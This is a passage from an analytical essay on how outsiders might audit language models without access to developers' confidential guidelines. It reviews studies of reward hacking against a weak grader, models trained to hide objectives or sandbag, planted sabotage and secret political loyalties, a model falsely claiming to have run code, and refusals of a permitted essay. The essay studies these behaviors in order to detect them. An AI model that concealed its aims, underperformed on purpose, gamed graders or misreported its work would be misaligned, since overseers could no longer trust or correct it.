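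In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec allows arguments from across the spectrum of opinion. A confidential instruction about vaccines would explain this, but so would caution the models had learned from examples of refusing other requests.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Of 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% as violations or unclear, compared with about 36% for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and agreement among all three was only moderate (kappa 0.42). The judges were given the complete specification but still often disagreed about what it required, for example over whether a homeschooling curriculum that leaves out evolution is factually unreliable or merely incomplete. The scenarios were deliberately difficult,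 so violations should be much rarer in everyday use. Several of the researchers also had ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though OpenAI's o3 was one of the judges.

### When the text does the grading

The text has a more direct role when it is a rubric or a set of written principles, because a machine grader applies it to every answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how their use has spread from open-ended questions to mathematics, where they can penalize bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. *RUBAS* (2026) uses rubrics to train AI agents to act safely.

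Gunjal and colleagues at the vendor Scale AI provide some of the clearest evidence that the grading text matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria per question. Their best method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training in which the grader simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. In a further experiment, they varied what the grader received, training the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others.

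| What the grader received during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, produced without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, produced with reference answers | 35.9% |

Changing the grading text moved the score by up to 12 points. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the answer was concise and contained correct information, worked worse than rubrics written for each question. But not every line of a rubric had an effect. Removing the criteria about common mistakes left the score at 37.2%, and removing the labels ranking criteria by importance raised it to 38.8%.

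These results may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored higher than its answers deserved.

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested this by keeping the rubrics the same and changing the grader. They tracked the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied during training and had three stronger models check those judgments. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common grading error was giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. If a rubric required the ibuprofen dose and a warning about bleeding, a model could learn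 to give the dose alone. An auditor would therefore need to know both the rubric and which grader the developer used.

Using a stronger grader didn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that reward an answer for including something, which may have encouraged the model to make more claims and so more mistakes. The researchers describe this link as correlational. If it holds, an auditor could learn as much from a rubric's omissions as from its contents.

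Anthropic's Constitutional AI similarly trains on written principles, with a model rather than a labeler deciding which of two answers better fits a principle. But a broad principle leaves the grader plenty of room for interpretation, as the disagreement among Zhang and colleagues' judges suggests. On the narrow criteria in the medical rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the three stronger models 92% of the time. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that having a model apply the text makes behavior follow it more closely mainly when the text is specific.

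### Training one model under two guidelines

Gunjal and colleagues nearly ran the experiment that would settle how much guidelines matter, but all their rubrics were meant to produce good medical answers. A direct test would use guidelines meant to produce different behavior.

Researchers would take one base model, one set of prompts and one set of paired answers, and assign labelers at random to guideline A or guideline B. A third group would also use guideline A, to show how much the results vary when only the labelers change. The researchers would train a model on each group's labels with identical settings, then ask all three models new questions about medicine doses. If $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_{A'}$ are the shares of answers that state the dose, a rough estimate of the guideline's effect is

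$$|p_A-p_B|-|p_A-p_{A'}|$$

With shares of 85%, 35% and 80%, the effect would be 45 percentage points. The researchers would have to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same labels can produce different models. They should also ask the models about related subjects that neither guideline mentions, such as bandages or alcohol, to see how far the effect spreads.

A second test would measure how much reading guideline A helps an auditor predict the first model's answers. One group would read the guideline and another only the published specification before making predictions. If those who read the guideline did no better, it would be of little use for predicting behavior, even if it revealed what the developer wanted.

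The researchers could then gradually add users' ratings and AI-generated feedback until the difference between the models disappeared. This step is probably the most important, because commercial models learn from many signals and developers don't publish how much weight each one gets. A university could afford the rubric version of the experiment on a small model, since Gunjal and colleagues needed only one machine with eight graphics processors for each training run. Only a developer could repeat the experiment with the mixture of data behind a commercial model, and none appears to have published such a test.

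## Whether outsiders can work out the intended behavior without the guidelines

Outsiders can question a finished commercial model thousands of times, though they can't retrain it under two different guidelines. If enough questions revealed what the developer had asked for, access to the guidelines would matter much less. A sceptic could add that nobody needs to know what the developer asked for, because only the model's behavior affects people.

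### The case for testing behavior alone

If a model tells a user to take a dangerous dose of ibuprofen, the dose is just as dangerous even if the guideline required labelers to check every figure against the leaflet. Documents can also mislead outsiders about a model's training or behavior. The excerpt in the InstructGPT paper gives the opposite priorities to the ones labelers followed in training, and GPT-4o flattered its users despite the Model Spec's guidance against it.

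Testing also finds behavior that developers probably never requested in any guideline. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses two cases that other researchers had found this way. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, expresses apparent emotional distress after several exchanges with a user. A version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code it cannot run.

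Someone who tests only the public chatbot needs no permission from the developer, can publish her prompts so that others can repeat the test, and has nothing to redact. METR, by contrast, had to leave much of its best evidence out of its report on Anthropic's research.

Audits of this kind can catch serious problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. However, five models is a small sample, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

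The case for testing is nearly decisive when a hospital is choosing a chatbot or a regulator wants to know whether a model gives safe doses. The case is weaker for behavior that rarely appears, and testing doesn't help much with promises about what a developer will or won't train a model to do.

### A rule that affects one prompt in 10,000

Suppose the owner of a chatbot company also owns a brand of pain-relief gel, and the company's confidential guidelines require labelers to favor answers that recommend the gel to people with sore knees. If about one prompt in 10,000 comes from such a person, an auditor who draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use has a 37% chance of missing the rule completely. She would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of encountering the rule at least once. A chatbot that answers 100 million prompts a day would apply it about 10,000 times a day.

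An outsider can run 30,000 prompts cheaply, but she also has to notice the one answer that matters. A single recommendation of gel for a sore knee, for example, would not look odd, because gel is a reasonable suggestion.

An auditor who had read the guideline could go straight to the question about knees. Suppose the model recommends this brand in 90% of its answers, while comparable models do so in 20%. If she asks five times, the probability of getting at least four recommendations is 92% for this model and below 1% for a comparable one.

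An outside researcher who correctly suspects which topic a rule covers can find its effects with fewer prompts, though she would still need many. Suppose a rule affects one prompt in 10,000, all of them about health, and health makes up 5% of all prompts. The rule then affects one health prompt in 500, so testing about 1,500 health prompts would give her a 95% chance of including at least one that it affects.

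*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to forecast a model's behavior over up to 1,000 times as many queries. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a particular behavior, then bases the forecast on the highest of these probabilities. The tester has to name the behavior first, so the method would suit a developer worried about help with dangerous chemistry, but not an auditor who doesn't know which behaviors to look for.

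Outsiders learn little about how a model behaves by asking it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do in a situation with what they did, and found a correlation of only 0.04. The models seem to describe how AI assistants behave in general. Capable models may also recognize a test and behave better during it, which makes a clean result weaker evidence, as *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues.

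Even if the auditor establishes that the model recommends the gel unusually often, she won't know why. The owner's instruction would explain it, but so would thousands of web pages advertising the gel in the initial training data, or a group of labelers who happened to like it. She could measure the habit more precisely by testing more prompts, but that wouldn't help her tell which explanation is right.

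### An objective that researchers hid on purpose

The best-known attempt to find a model's concealed aim is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built an open replica by training it on artificially written documents and examples of the behavior, then training it not to disclose its objective. An auditing-game model of this kind learned 52 supposed biases, all of them false. *Diff Mining* (2026) records one of them, that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Someone given a fish recipe containing chocolate would see that something was wrong,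 but would have little reason to suspect that a theory about reward models was the cause.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, recovered the objective, but asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions.

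This is fairly encouraging for auditors with deep access, since no team had to be told the objective. It is less encouraging for the public, because users of ChatGPT or Claude can't examine those models' internal activity. The teams also had good reason to expect there was something to find.

Later work on the replica showed that an auditor can find many of a model's biases and still miss the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues trained an "introspection adapter", a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, using hundreds of other models whose planted behaviors they knew. The replica's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned the goal shared by all 52 biases, which was to get high scores from reward models.

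A different kind of game produced a much worse result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere asked a team to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities and wrongly flagged the other three. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the opposing side had trained the models specifically to cause mistakes. Still, a journalist or a small nonprofit would struggle to devote that many hours to one question, and a false accusation against a developer could harm both sides.

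### Knowing what to look for

*AuditBench* allows a more systematic comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 models and trained the models not to disclose it. The behaviors ranged from constant flattery to skepticism about AI regulation that appears only when a user discusses specific legislation. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without extra tools, then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

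The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examine the model's internals did worse than the best tool, so deeper access doesn't always produce a better audit. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22%.

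These figures probably overstate the auditor's success in one respect, because an outsider who published ten accusations, one of which was true, would not persuade many people. But the agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

The agent reliably found habits such as flattery, which appear in ordinary answers. It did badly with behavior that depends on the subject or the user. In one set of runs, it found the skepticism about AI regulation once in 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because features related to AI governance prompted the agent to ask about that topic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy.

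A guideline would give an auditing agent hypotheses to test. None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* included a guideline, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much one would help. It would be useful to test whether the agent can find the relevant rule in a realistic 200-page guideline.

Later studies partly answer this by varying what the auditor knows. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favor one politician covertly under narrow conditions. Their fixed sets of test questions detected nothing when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if she knew the conditions. Once she had the name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts (5 out of 30). Knowing the rule therefore helps less with models trained to conceal what they do than in the gel example, where reading the rule makes the test easy.

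Kane and colleagues instead used brief training to test for suspected behaviors. They took five models with hidden behaviors and five controls without them, which the researchers couldn't tell apart using ten kinds of prompting. They then trained each model briefly on open examples of the suspected behavior, changing only a small share of its parameters. The models that already had the behavior picked it up faster.

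The same method worked on the version of Qwen that invents code runs. When training could change only 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced for that behavior. It reached 0% for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier search had failed to find in the model. The auditor needs to suspect the behavior and be able to train the model, but she doesn't need to know when the behavior appears. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

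Training data also helps. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a reporting add-on for each model from the data used to fine-tune it, and detected all seven behaviors they had planted. The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues, which doesn't use that data, missed some of them and instead confidently described behaviors that the models didn't have. But a developer that refuses to show outsiders its guidelines is unlikely to give them its training data.

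### Working backwards from the labels

An outsider who obtained the labelers' choices but not their instructions could try to reconstruct the instructions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated way to do this. The method reverses Constitutional AI by starting with judgments and looking for the principles behind them.

A language model reads each pair of answers and the labeler's choice between them, then proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the software keeps those that best predict the labelers' choices. The researchers check the final list by having a model judge pairs with it and counting how often the model agrees with the original labels.

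In the most demanding test, Findeis and colleagues reversed a set of human choices, so that the answer people had rejected became the preferred one. On pairs it hadn't seen, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels when given the inferred principles and 27% without them. On a larger sample, the figures were 61% and 34%.

The method clearly recovered something about the labels. However, anyone who noticed that the labels were reversed could have scored about 73% on the first sample and 66% on the second by always choosing the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice. On the original, unreversed labels, GPT-4o did roughly as well without the principles as with them, because it already shares most of people's general preferences. High agreement on such data is therefore weak evidence that the principles are the right ones.

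Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that they can't show that labelers used any of them. In an invented example, labelers compare 100 pairs of answers about ibuprofen. In each pair, one answer gives the dose and the other refers the user to a pharmacist. The referral is longer in 94 pairs, and labelers choose it in 85 of those. In the other six, where the dose answer is longer, they choose the referral three times. Preferring the referral and preferring the longer answer therefore each match 88 of the 100 choices.

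The rules "prefer the referral" and "prefer the longer answer" each predict 88 of the 100 choices, though only the first would be a medical policy; the second would be a bad habit. An analyst could collect more pairs in which the rules disagree if she could hire the same labelers. Someone who had read the guideline would know which rule, if either, the developer had asked for.

The method can reveal preferences that a guideline doesn't contain. Some of the lists it inferred from ordinary human choices included a preference for wordy or redundant answers, which the labelers probably never consciously followed. A developer could compare such a list with its own guideline to see where labelers had departed from it. Most outsiders can't do this for commercial models, because the labels are usually as confidential as the instructions. They could ask a finished model to choose between pairs of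 answers and infer principles from its choices, but those principles would describe what the model had learned, not what its labelers were told to prefer.

### Telling a mismatch from an instruction

Since guidelines bear on developer intent and tests on the learned objective, an outsider needs both to say that a model departs from what its developer wanted. The possible combinations for the ibuprofen question are:

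| What the guideline favors | What the model usually does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The referral | Refers the user | The developer asked for it |
| The dose | Refers the user | Training went wrong, or something else outweighed the labels |
| The referral | Gives the dose | The same, though users may be less likely to complain |
| Neither | Refers the user | A side effect of training, or an instruction that isn't in the guideline |

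Testing the model reveals only the middle column, where three of the four rows are identical, and someone who reads only the guideline can't tell the first row from the third. The explanations are only likely, because a model may have had the habit before any labeler saw its answers.

In Altman's terms, the first row is a decision and the second is a bug. Stress tests against a published specification can find a mismatch where the public text is specific enough, but they can't show whether a confidential instruction caused the mismatch.

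### Aims that nobody wrote down

The fourth row is the hardest to investigate because the guideline doesn't address the behavior. The cause may be innocent. Kutsyk and Zieliński included models that had learned a narrow bad behavior from their training data and then begun to misbehave more broadly, in ways one would not have predicted from the data alone. No instruction described the broader behavior because nobody had intended it.

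A mismatch between the guidelines and the model's behavior may also be deliberate. Lamerton and Roger used training examples to give a politician an advantage, so a chief executive who built in a secret loyalty the same way could show an auditor labeling guidelines with no trace of it.

Reviewing the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 training conversations at a time and rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data promoted the politician, five of the seven top-rated conversations were planted. When the share was about 3%, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These numbers are small, but a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that more sophisticated attackers might get past such a review.

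If an auditor finds that a model favors someone but finds no written instruction that explains it, she can rule out the guidelines she has read as the source. To show that anyone intended the favoritism, she would have to trace it to particular training data and ask the people who included that data.
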